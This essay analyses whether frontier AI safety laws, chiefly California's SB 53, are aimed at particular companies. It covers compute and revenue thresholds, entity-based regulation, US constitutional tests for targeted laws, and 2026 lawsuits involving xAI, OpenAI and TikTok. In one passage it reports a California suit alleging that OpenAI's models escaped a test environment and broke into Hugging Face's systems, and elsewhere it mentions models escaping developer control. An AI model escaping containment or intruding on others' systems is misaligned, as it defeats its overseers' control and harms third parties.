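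Supporters of the bill made these statements to answer people who feared for small companies, and they used "target" to describe the bill's scope. Without that context, the statements look like confessions. They are strong evidence that supporters meant to leave small developers out, but they don't show whether supporters also wanted to burden the large ones for some reason other than safety.

The case for linking size to risk rests on the computation used to train models. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says that, for a given type of model, training computation correlates strongly with capability. It is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The models that use the most computation cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold at that level automatically spares smaller developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that scaling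 made the field easier to watch, because a company that wanted a better model needed scarce chips and energy that a regulator could track. If this is right, a law can be based entirely on risk and still cover only a few rich companies.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of where to draw the line. It came from a group that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, and one of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. The report defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies closer scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Thresholds are always imperfect, because they divide developers into two groups although most risks rise gradually, and because they must rely on something measurable even when the risk itself cannot be fully measured. The report still considers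 them necessary, because without them a government cannot scale a company's duties to the danger and to the company's resources.

The report distinguishes four things that a threshold might measure, and recommends choosing the one that fits the law's aim.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Where it fits or falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, revenue | Suits a law meant to shield start-ups; can miss a small company with a dangerous model |
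| The cost of the model | Training computation | A developer can estimate it before training; it predicts risk only roughly |
| The model's abilities | Results on tests of finding software flaws | Suits a law against misuse; nobody knows the results until the model exists |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Suits a law about widespread disruption; nobody knows the figure until after release |

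Computation is an appealing threshold largely because it can be measured before a model is released. A state cannot easily require precautions during training if a developer learns only after release that the law applies. It also matters whether others can verify which companies are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule under which companies decided for themselves whether they were in scope, and many did not comply. They still advise against using computation alone, and would use it as an easy first filter to find developers that may deserve a closer look.

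The report gives some support to critics of the revenue threshold, and the business groups quoted it in their letter. It calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because they can miss a small company such as DeepSeek and can cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids the second problem, because a bank with enormous revenue has no duties under the law until it trains a frontier model. It does not avoid the first, because its revenue threshold exempts some developers from the heavier duties even though their models exceed the computation threshold meant to identify models of concern.

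SB 1047's cost threshold involved a similar compromise. Brookings explains that the $100 million test was meant to keep cheaper computing from bringing smaller companies under the bill over time. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the two tests coincided. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could reach 10^26 operations for $50 million and stay outside the bill until it had used twice as many, even though a model trained with 10^26 operations would be no less capable than before. Understanding AI pointed out that anyone who feared powerful models should see this as a failure, since the law would exempt more and more of them. The amendment makes sense as protection for small developers, but a concern with risk alone would not have produced it.

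A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports SB 53's limited scope, uses the figure that algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many after four years, or 1.25 × 10^25. The law would then miss the new model while still covering an older, less efficient one. Andreessen Horowitz had made a cruder version of this point against SB 1047. Its *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* claimed that the Apple Macintosh G4, an old desktop computer, had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. That claim confuses the power of a computer with the total number of operations used to train a model, which the bill measured.

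The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. It notes that the European Commission can already amend the EU's thresholds, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. A capability-based definition would follow risk more closely and make it harder to argue that the law singles out large companies, but coverage would then depend on tests whose meaning experts still dispute.

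SB 53's lighter duties apply to any company that trains a large enough model, whatever its revenue. The claim that few firms are covered because few build such models is therefore right about those duties. It is incomplete for the heavier duties, which also depend on a company's revenue.

### Regulating the companies openly

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think lawmakers should stop basing a law's coverage on models. Under their proposal, a law would apply to any person or company that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and see the small number as an advantage because a government with few technical experts can concentrate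 on the developers that matter most.

They argue first that training computation is becoming a worse guide to capability. Their main example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024 that could reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's thresholds, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models like this perform better when they use more computation to reason about a question, and that computation is not part of the training total.

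The total is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate the data that trains another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a law has to specify whether that computation counts. Two states could decide this differently, and a company could count its computation in a way that keeps it just below the threshold. SB 53 deals with part of this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but it does not settle every case that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise.

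Another argument is that some of the worst risks do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the method behind its most powerful systems, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. A rule about models would not cover any of these. The paper compares AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if their procedures fail. It contrasts them with drug makers, whose pills do not usually become riskier after they leave the factory. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, while it regulates drugs mainly one by one.

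In their view, testing directly for dangerous abilities would not solve the problem. Experts disagree about which abilities matter and how to detect them, and many would first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A law that applied only after a developer had found a dangerous ability would also give developers a reason not to test for one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat jointly controlled companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier. They admit that their approach would then be insufficient and that they "do not have any very good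 answer" for the remaining developers, but maintain that the most advanced companies would still need rules of their own.

A law's narrow scope does not by itself prove hostility towards the firms it covers, because someone can want the law to cover a few known firms for safety reasons and still prefer that it require little of them. The proposal is open about roughly which firms it would cover, but it takes no position on how heavy their duties should be, and lists options from publishing basic information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. Ball, who co-wrote it, had also publicly criticised the criminal penalties in SB 1047, so he was probably not looking for ways to punish AI companies.

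A spending test is also less open than SB 53 to the complaint about the supermarket chain, because AI spending is a better measure than total revenue of how seriously a company is pursuing the frontier. The federal FRONTIER Act comes close to this approach by combining a low revenue threshold with a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years. SB 53 is a hybrid in the paper's terms, because the computation used to train a model brings a company under the law, but many of the duties concern how the company governs itself.

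According to Lawfare, the executive branch is now also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, and a government supervisor would oversee it. Its membership list would show explicitly which companies are regulated. The plan would also revive the worry about capture, since critics expect the industry to dominate such a body.

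### Why exempt a low-revenue developer of an equally capable model?

If SB 53 imposes heavier duties because of danger, those duties should also apply to the start-up that has the same model as the supermarket chain. Defenders of the exemption can give several replies.

One reason given for the revenue threshold is that small companies are less likely to build powerful models. Anthropic gave this reason in its letter of support, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. It is true of small companies in general, but the computation threshold already excludes those that have not trained a frontier model. The revenue threshold affects only small companies that have trained one, so the claim that they are unlikely to do so does not justify exempting them.

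Another reply is that a small company may be unable to comply. Bommasani and colleagues say that regulation should leave organisations with the resources to meet their duties, and a start-up has fewer lawyers and safety staff than Google. This reply is weak at 2024 training prices but grows stronger as computing becomes cheaper. If full compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, which would be unwelcome but affordable for a company that had just paid for the run. If the same run later cost $10 million, compliance would add 50 per cent.

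Whether inability to pay justifies exempting a start-up also depends on the duty. SB 53 sets no particular safety standard for the framework it requires, so a small company could describe modest precautions in a short document. It would find it much harder to afford the yearly audit in Illinois, or the outside evaluation every 120 days that the Massachusetts Senate proposed. Inability to pay is a better reason for exempting a start-up from these audits and evaluations than for letting it keep its risk assessments private.

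Defenders can also say that revenue indicates how widely people use a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how an attack on a system with hundreds of millions of users could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. An attack on a start-up with few customers could not do that kind of damage. But SB 53 also covers dangers that don't depend on the number of users. A model could help a single user make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control before it had any users. Revenue is also a poor measure of use. A supermarket that develops a model earns its revenue from groceries, and a company that gives its model away may have millions of users and no income from them.

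The last reply is that the state wants to protect start-ups, and it is the most convincing because it openly gives a reason other than risk. California's legislators added a revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Bommasani and colleagues say a revenue or headcount threshold may be appropriate for this aim. *More on SB 53* also grants the practical case for an exemption, which may stop the law from shielding established companies against new ones. An exemption would benefit any small developer, including ones that do not exist yet, so it does not favour a particular rival.

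Defenders of SB 53 who give this reply can no longer say that the law follows risk alone. It balances risk against competition, and large developers carry the heavier duties partly because legislators were willing to burden them but not small developers. The law does therefore treat companies differently by size, but this kind of compromise is common and requires no ill will towards the companies above the threshold.

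The July version of the bill addressed the conflict. It would have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but not add less well-resourced developers, or ones well behind the frontier, unless the legislature passed a new law. The bill would have required the attorney general to report promptly to the legislature on finding that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, and to propose a way to manage it.

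## How courts decide whether a law was aimed at a company

American law has no single rule against aiming a law at a company, so a company that thinks a legislature singled it out has to bring a specific constitutional claim. How much the legislators' motives matter depends on the claim. Judges don't consider motive at all under some claims, while under others, proof that legislators wanted to punish the company can decide the case. A court may therefore uphold a law even if the legislators who wrote it disliked the company, or strike one down without ruling on their motives.

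A company can challenge a frontier AI law mainly by claiming that the law denies it equal protection, punishes it without a trial, or burdens a few speakers. In interstate commerce cases, some of which concern size thresholds, courts ask instead whether a state has favoured local businesses over outsiders.

### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone equal protection of the laws, and courts hold Congress to a similar rule. Every law treats some people differently, so judges look closely only at laws that classify by traits such as race or that restrict a fundamental right. They apply a much more lenient test, called rational basis review, to business regulation. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), a law passes if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could supply a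 rational reason for the distinction it makes.

*Beach* was about satellite dishes on apartment buildings. A federal law required cable television operators to obtain a local franchise, but exempted an operator whose dish served only buildings under common ownership. An operator that linked separately owned buildings still needed a franchise. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that even the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administered the law, was "unaware of any desirable policy" behind the distinction beyond what one appeals judge had suggested. The appeals court dismissed that suggestion as "a naked intuition" and struck the distinction down.

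The Supreme Court reversed and offered two possible reasons of its own for the distinction. Common ownership might be a rough sign that a system was small, and the costs of regulating a small system might outweigh the benefits. An operator with a dish on one building might also have an advantage over rivals in serving neighbouring buildings, and so become a local monopoly. The Court held that it did not matter whether either reason had actually motivated Congress, that legislators may act on speculation without evidence, and that a challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for the law. It also said that courts can hardly review exactly where a legislature draws a line, because the legislature has to draw it somewhere.

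Hostility can still matter in some cases. In U.S. Department of Agriculture v. Moreno (1973), the Court struck down a rule that denied food stamps to households containing unrelated people. The record suggested that Congress wanted to exclude "hippies", and the Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate purpose. But it also found that the government's innocent explanation, preventing fraud, could not account for the rule. A company that could prove lawmakers disliked it would also have to show that nothing else explains the law.

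In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue as a "class of one", meaning a person whom the government intentionally treats differently from others in the same situation, without a rational basis. Grace Olech had asked her village to connect her house to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of her land, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She said that officials were angry about an earlier lawsuit, but the Court said she did not need to prove ill will.

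The claim is narrow. Olech challenged an official decision about one pipe, and she could point to neighbours who had received better terms. A company challenging a statute would have to find a competitor that is alike in every relevant way, show that the law spares it, and rule out every rational explanation for the difference. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed only with the result, worried that ordinary zoning disputes would become constitutional cases if claimants didn't have to show some element of vindictiveness.

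### Bills of attainder

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named or easily identified person or firm without a trial. A challenger has to prove that the law both identifies its target and punishes it. In Nixon v. Administrator of General Services (1977), the Supreme Court used three tests to decide whether a law punishes.

- The historical test compares the burden with the penalties that legislatures once imposed in this way, such as execution, imprisonment, banishment, confiscation and exclusion from an occupation.
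- The functional test asks whether the law, given the type and severity of its burdens, can reasonably serve some purpose other than punishment.
- The motivational test asks whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish.

After Richard Nixon resigned as president, he made an agreement with the government that would have allowed his White House tapes to eventually be destroyed. Congress then passed a law that gave the government custody of his tapes and papers. The law named him and covered no other president. The Supreme Court upheld it because earlier presidents' papers were already in libraries, Nixon's were in danger, and preserving them served purposes other than punishment. It called Nixon "a legitimate class of one". Naming the target is the clearest of the five meanings of targeting, but it was not enough to make the law a punishment.

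A company can persuade a court that a law was meant to punish it. After a leak shut down Consolidated Edison's Indian Point 2 nuclear plant in 2000, New York's legislature barred the company from passing the costs of the shutdown on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck down the law in Consolidated Edison v. Pataki (2002) because the legislature had in effect found the company at fault for a past event and fined it. Angry statements by legislators can help prove an intent to punish, but judges require unmistakable evidence, and a few harsh speeches are rarely enough.

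### Rules that fall on a few speakers

Courts are more suspicious when a law burdens speech. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Supreme Court considered a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publishers used, which exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers, owed anything, and the company that owned the Minneapolis Star paid about two-thirds of the total.

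The Court struck the tax down. It saw no sign, apart from the tax's structure, that Minnesota meant to censor, and it held that a challenger did not have to prove such a motive. A government that can place a special burden on a few newspapers can threaten them with it, whereas many voters would resist an increase in a tax that everybody pays. Minnesota defended the exemption as fair to small papers, but the Court replied that when so few publishers pay, the tax begins to look more like a penalty on the largest ones than help for struggling businesses.

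Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland (1987) applied similar reasoning to a sales tax that covered a general-interest magazine but exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports journals. Officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable, which made the rule worse than Minnesota's. Again the Court required no proof of bad motive. In Leathers v. Medlock (1991), the Court limited the principle by allowing Arkansas to tax cable television while exempting newspapers. That tax applied to about 100 cable systems and did not depend on what they showed.

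In these cases, courts rely largely on a law's narrow effect, where in other cases they might rely on motive. The government has to justify the burden because it falls on a few speakers, whatever legislators were thinking.

### A neutral clause that fitted only Rupert Murdoch

The closest precedent for a law that names nobody but fits one company is the D.C. Circuit's *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988). An FCC rule barred a company from owning a daily newspaper and a television station in the same community. Rupert Murdoch's News America owned both in New York and in Boston, under temporary waivers from the FCC. On 22 December 1987, Congress passed a 471-page spending resolution. One provision, sponsored by Senator Ernest Hollings, stopped the FCC from reconsidering the rule, and its last 18 words also stopped the agency from extending existing temporary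 waivers.

Those words did not name any company. But according to the majority in *News America Publishing Inc v Federal Communications Commission*, News America was the only holder of such a waiver on the day the resolution became law. The company asked for an extension on 14 January 1988, and the FCC refused five days later because of the provision.

Murdoch said that the provision was an attempt to silence his Boston newspaper's criticism of Senator Edward Kennedy. The court ruled for him but "declined to inquire into Congress's motives", the Los Angeles Times' *Court Voids Bill Singling Out Murdoch* reported. The majority in *News America Pub., Inc. v. F.C.C* called the 18-word provision "general in form but not in reality". Because it burdened a single publisher and broadcaster, the judges applied a stricter test than they would to an ordinary economic law, drawing on both free speech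 and equal protection.

Judge Stephen Williams recounted speeches by Senators Hollings and Kennedy before concluding that the provision "strikes at Murdoch with the precision of a laser beam", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Restores FCC’s Right to Grant Murdoch Waivers*. The two reports are compatible if Williams used the speeches to establish whom the clause would hit, without deciding why the senators wanted to hit Murdoch. Of the five meanings of targeting, the court found tailoring and did not need to find hostility.

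Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented in *News America Publishing Inc v Federal Communications Commission*. He accepted that the clause affected only one company, but he thought Congress had a legitimate worry that the FCC could keep extending a temporary waiver until it became permanent, without the company ever meeting the heavy burden that a permanent waiver required. This explains why Congress might want to limit extensions, but not why the limit should apply only to waivers that already existed. A broadcaster that obtained a temporary waiver the following week could have asked for an extension, even though the danger to the rule would have been the same.

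*News America* shows that a court can recognize a law's target even when the law is worded generally. But it was a split decision by one appeals court, and it depended partly on Murdoch being a publisher. A manufacturer in his position might have faced the test in *Beach* and lost.

### The evidence courts use to find purpose

When a claim does depend on purpose, courts usually start with Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes. The Supreme Court held that a harsher effect on Black residents did not make the refusal unconstitutional unless race was one of the reasons for it. The Court also listed evidence that a judge might consider when deciding whether it was.

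- **Impact.** A decision may bear much more heavily on one group than another. This is a starting point, and only an extreme pattern that nothing else explains will prove purpose alone.
- **Historical background.** A series of earlier official acts against the same group makes an innocent reading of the latest one less likely.
- **The sequence of events.** The Court's example was a town that suddenly changes the zoning of a site after learning of plans for integrated housing there.
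- **Departures from the norm.** Officials may skip their usual procedure, or reach a result that the factors they normally consider important would not support.
- **Statements by the decision-makers.** These include minutes, reports and remarks from the time. Judges can occasionally hear testimony from the officials themselves, though legal privilege often prevents it.

The suburb won. It had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedure, and the rezoning would have conflicted with an established policy of using apartment buildings as a buffer between houses and businesses.

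The Court added a mixed-motive test. If challengers prove that an improper reason played a part, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without that reason. This matters for any law with a serious public purpose, because a few hostile votes may not have changed the result.

Two years later, in Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Court distinguished intending a harm from foreseeing it. Massachusetts gave veterans priority for civil service jobs, and more than 98 per cent of its veterans were men. Legislators must have known that women would lose out on jobs. The Court upheld the preference because a discriminatory purpose requires that legislators chose the policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The same distinction applies to legislators who know which companies a computation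 threshold will cover.

*Arlington Heights* grew out of cases about race discrimination, but courts have since used its list of factors in disputes over sex discrimination and electoral districts. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), two justices used it to examine a city's ban on animal sacrifice, passed after a Santeria church announced it would open there. In 2020, a plurality of the Court used it to reject a claim that the government had ended a programme for young immigrants out of hostility to Latinos.

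In all these disputes, the Constitution already treats the suspected purpose as improper. It has no comparable rule against wanting to regulate a large company. The *Arlington Heights* list can help a judge, or anyone else, work out what legislators intended, but a company still needs a legal claim for which that intent matters.

### Whether motive should matter

The leading case for ignoring motive is United States v. O'Brien (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. Destroying a draft card had recently become a crime, and he argued that Congress had passed the law to silence protesters. The Supreme Court ruled that an alleged bad motive was not a reason to strike down an otherwise valid law.

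The Court's first reason was that legislators may vote for the same law with different motives. Only three members of Congress had spoken about the substance of the measure on the floor, although the House passed it by 393 votes to 1. The Court thought the stakes were too high to guess at everyone else's motives.

The other reason was that striking the law down might achieve nothing, because Congress could pass the same words again after somebody made a "wiser" speech. The public would have lost a useful law in the meantime, and legislators would have learned only to be more careful about what they said.

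Lower courts still follow *O'Brien*. Alabama's legislature barred public employees from paying dues to certain political organisations by payroll deduction, and a teachers' union claimed the law was retaliation for its political speech. A federal appeals court relied on *O'Brien* to reject the claim (*In re Hubbard*, 2015) and refused to make the legislators hand over their files. A technology company that accused lawmakers of retaliating for its lobbying would face the same obstacle, at least if the law was valid on its face.

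Critics of *O'Brien* can reply that courts often infer the purposes of groups, including companies and city councils. Courts do not need to count the reasons behind each vote, because a measure's text, the order of events and the alternatives that the legislature rejected may show what the measure was for. The legislature also might not re-enact a measure that a court struck down, since lawmakers would have to defend it again in public, perhaps after an election, and might not find a majority without the improper reason.

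Hunter v. Underwood (1985) supports this reply. The Supreme Court struck down a clause of Alabama's 1901 constitution that took the vote from people convicted of various minor offences. The president of the constitutional convention had said openly that the aim was white supremacy. Alabama argued that the delegates had also wanted to exclude poor whites, but the Court found that they would not have adopted the clause without the racial motive. It did not decide whether the state could later adopt the same clause without that motive.

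Most legislative records contain no admission as clear as that one, and *O'Brien*'s warning about guesswork matters most when the evidence is only a few remarks. The reply to that warning is strongest for carefully drafted laws like the Murdoch clause, because a court that read only the text would not see that they were aimed at a company.

### Applying the tests to SB 53

The following is analysis, since no court has applied these tests to California's SB 53.

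An ordinary equal protection claim would almost certainly fail. A legislature could rationally believe that models trained with more computation are more capable, and that companies with more revenue can bear heavier duties. The second reason closely resembles one the Court accepted in *Beach*, that small systems might not be worth regulating. It is awkward that a start-up would escape duties that apply to a supermarket chain with an identical model, but a law can pass this test even if it draws imperfect lines. A class-of-one claim would also fail, unless a company could find a rival with a comparable model and revenue that the law did not cover.

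An attainder claim looks no stronger. SB 53 requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which does not resemble banishment or confiscation. Its fines depend on the state proving a violation, not on the legislature declaring a company guilty of past conduct. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, gives the law a nonpunitive purpose, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

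The Murdoch clause makes a useful comparison, because both laws use neutral words and reached few companies on their first day.

| Feature | Murdoch clause | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered at first | One | A few developers |
| Whether others can enter the class | No, because it covered only waivers that already existed | Yes, by training a model above 10^26 operations and, for the heavier duties, earning more than $500 million |
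| Whether the stated aim explains the line | It explains a limit on extensions, but not one confined to existing waivers | It explains the computation threshold; protecting small firms explains the revenue threshold |

The free speech claim is the most serious. SB 53 compels companies to speak, and it requires the most speech from a few large ones. The best defence of its revenue threshold is that it protects start-ups, but Minnesota defended its exemption for small newspapers in much the same way. California could answer that it is regulating a dangerous product, not taxing the press, and that the thresholds do not depend on a developer's opinions. But a developer could reply that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied strict scrutiny to another California law. Under that test, a state must show that a law is narrowly written to serve a compelling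 interest. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold* explains that the law restricted employers' meetings about politics and religion, and that the judges found it depended on both the speaker and the subject.

The same court's ruling of 9 November 2026 on climate disclosure is more relevant. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a challenge to two laws, one of which covers companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. By two votes to one, the judges let California require those companies to disclose their direct emissions and the emissions from energy they buy. They treated these as facts about a company's own business and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to satisfy than strict scrutiny. But they found California probably could not require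 reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, or on climate-related financial risk. They applied strict scrutiny to the risk reports because those called for predictive and subjective judgments.

SB 53 contains duties of both kinds. A notice that a safety incident has happened resembles a report of a company's own emissions. A published summary of how likely a model is to help cause a catastrophe is closer to the risk reports that the court rejected, though California might have a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors. If a court struck down the summary requirement, it would be because of what the law made developers say, and the ruling would not show that the legislature was aiming at OpenAI or any other company.

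### What courts had heard by December 2026

No court appears to have heard a claim that a frontier AI safety law was aimed at particular companies. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The lawsuits so far concern other AI laws, and Elon Musk's xAI brought the main ones.

The federal government has prepared to bring challenges of its own. A memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created a group whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. The listed grounds were unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, and any other illegality. The group was to consult White House advisers, including the special adviser for AI and crypto,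 about which laws to challenge. David Sacks held that post when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The memorandum's stated objection was that different rules in 50 states are hard to follow, "particularly for start-ups", which is nearly the opposite of saying that states are persecuting the largest developers.

The department's first intervention came in Colorado, in a suit xAI filed on 9 April 2026 against the state's SB 24-205. The law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, so it was not a frontier law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) lists xAI's arguments that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, used vague terms and, by exempting systems meant to increase diversity, classified people by race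 and other traits.

xAI also argued that the law had no statement of purpose or legislative findings, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). Under *Beach* that omission would be harmless, because a legislature need not explain itself. It would matter more under strict scrutiny, where a state has to prove a real and pressing interest. The complaint quoted doubts from leading Colorado Democrats as well. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law while worrying that it might "deter competition in an open market". Such a remark is evidence of an expected effect on business, and a poor sign of hostility to xAI.

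The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued only equal protection, in two counts. In the first, it argued that making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes would force them to discriminate by race, sex or religion. In the second, it challenged the exemption for systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Both counts concern the people whom an AI system judges, not whether Colorado singled out xAI or any other developer. The argument would not apply to a frontier law that imposes no duties about race or sex.

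It is unclear whether the Task Force itself was behind the intervention. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reported that the department did not answer when asked whether the case was part of the administration's review of state AI laws. But President Trump's order calling for the Task Force had criticised the Colorado law, and the department's complaint cited the same policy.

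No judge ruled on these arguments. All sides asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one based on disclosure, which Polis signed on 14 May. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) gives the votes as 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The lawsuit added pressure, but a working group that Polis had convened was already planning a rewrite.

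In August the department supported xAI again, this time in the company's lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department objected to the law's broad definition of intimate body parts, which would cover an artificial picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned states not to harm national and economic security. Minnesota's attorney general pointed to an estimate that xAI's Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Because the state was responding to xAI's lawsuit, citing the company's conduct does not necessarily show that it had xAI in mind when it passed the law.

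On 4 September the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In October the Justice Department folded the Task Force into a new body that also coordinates prosecutions for misuse of AI. The new body took over the Task Force's staff and open cases, ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported.

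A third xAI case could affect SB 53 sooner. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of the data used to train their models. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, says the law compels speech, destroys the value of trade secrets and is too vague. It also says California is discriminating against it because of its viewpoint, which is the closest any of these lawsuits comes to a claim of targeting. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on speech could undermine the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The trial court refused to block AB 2013. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the Ninth Circuit judges who heard the appeal on 18 November seemed sceptical of xAI's case.

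OpenAI has complained of being singled out by a lawsuit rather than a statute. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company after its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which rest on laws that apply to businesses generally. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. To turn that complaint into a class-of-one claim, OpenAI would have to show that Bonta had no rational reason to sue it while leaving similar companies alone, and he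 can cite the break-in as a reason.

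## What proof of purpose looks like when the government names the company

In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok, and in 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Neither measure is a frontier AI safety law, since the first concerned a foreign-owned social media app and the second concerned what the military may buy. But because each measure named its target, the judges in both disputes could concentrate on the government's reasons. In Anthropic's case, two courts considered the same few weeks of events and reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

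### The law that named TikTok

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying certain apps in the United States. For most companies, the ban applied only if the president found that an app under a foreign adversary's control was a significant threat to national security, after giving public notice and reporting to Congress. Congress named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, in the Act's definition of covered apps, so the ban applied to them without that procedure. ByteDance had 270 days to sell TikTok or lose its American business.

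TikTok argued that the law naming it was a bill of attainder, and the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in December 2024. Naming a company meets only half of the test, so TikTok still had to show that the law punished it. The court found that an order to sell did not resemble the penalties legislatures had historically imposed, and that the law served a purpose other than punishment, which was to protect national security. A forced sale also differs from confiscation because the owner keeps the proceeds. New York had made Consolidated Edison pay for a leak that had already happened, whereas Congress was guarding against what the Chinese government might do with TikTok later. The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the free speech claim, so it never considered the attainder claim.

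In TikTok v. Garland, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It assumed that the law burdened speech and accepted that Congress had singled out one platform. In the Minnesota newspaper case, the Court had treated a burden on a few publishers as enough to strike down a tax. But the justices thought a special feature of TikTok justified the different treatment, because a foreign adversary could use its control of the company to gather personal data on 170 million American users. They added that courts would have to examine a law aimed at any other speaker separately.

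The government had defended the law as a way to stop China from collecting the data and from secretly manipulating what the app showed people. TikTok argued that the second reason concerned the content of speech, so the whole law should face strict scrutiny. The Court applied a mixed-motive test, asking whether Congress would have passed the same provisions over data collection alone, and concluded that it would have. The House committee's report had focused overwhelmingly on data collection, and no legislator seemed to dispute that risk. The Court was also wary of parsing the motives behind a measure that passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

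The House vote is better evidence of purpose than the Senate vote. The House voted on the TikTok bill by itself, while the Senate voted on a package that also contained military aid for Ukraine and Israel. A senator could have voted for the package without having any view on TikTok.

The Court did not decide whether Congress also wanted to influence what Americans see, and such a motive would not have changed the result. A company suing over a frontier safety law could likewise prove that the sponsor was hostile and still lose. That proof would still answer the question for someone who only wants to know whether the sponsor was hostile.

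### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

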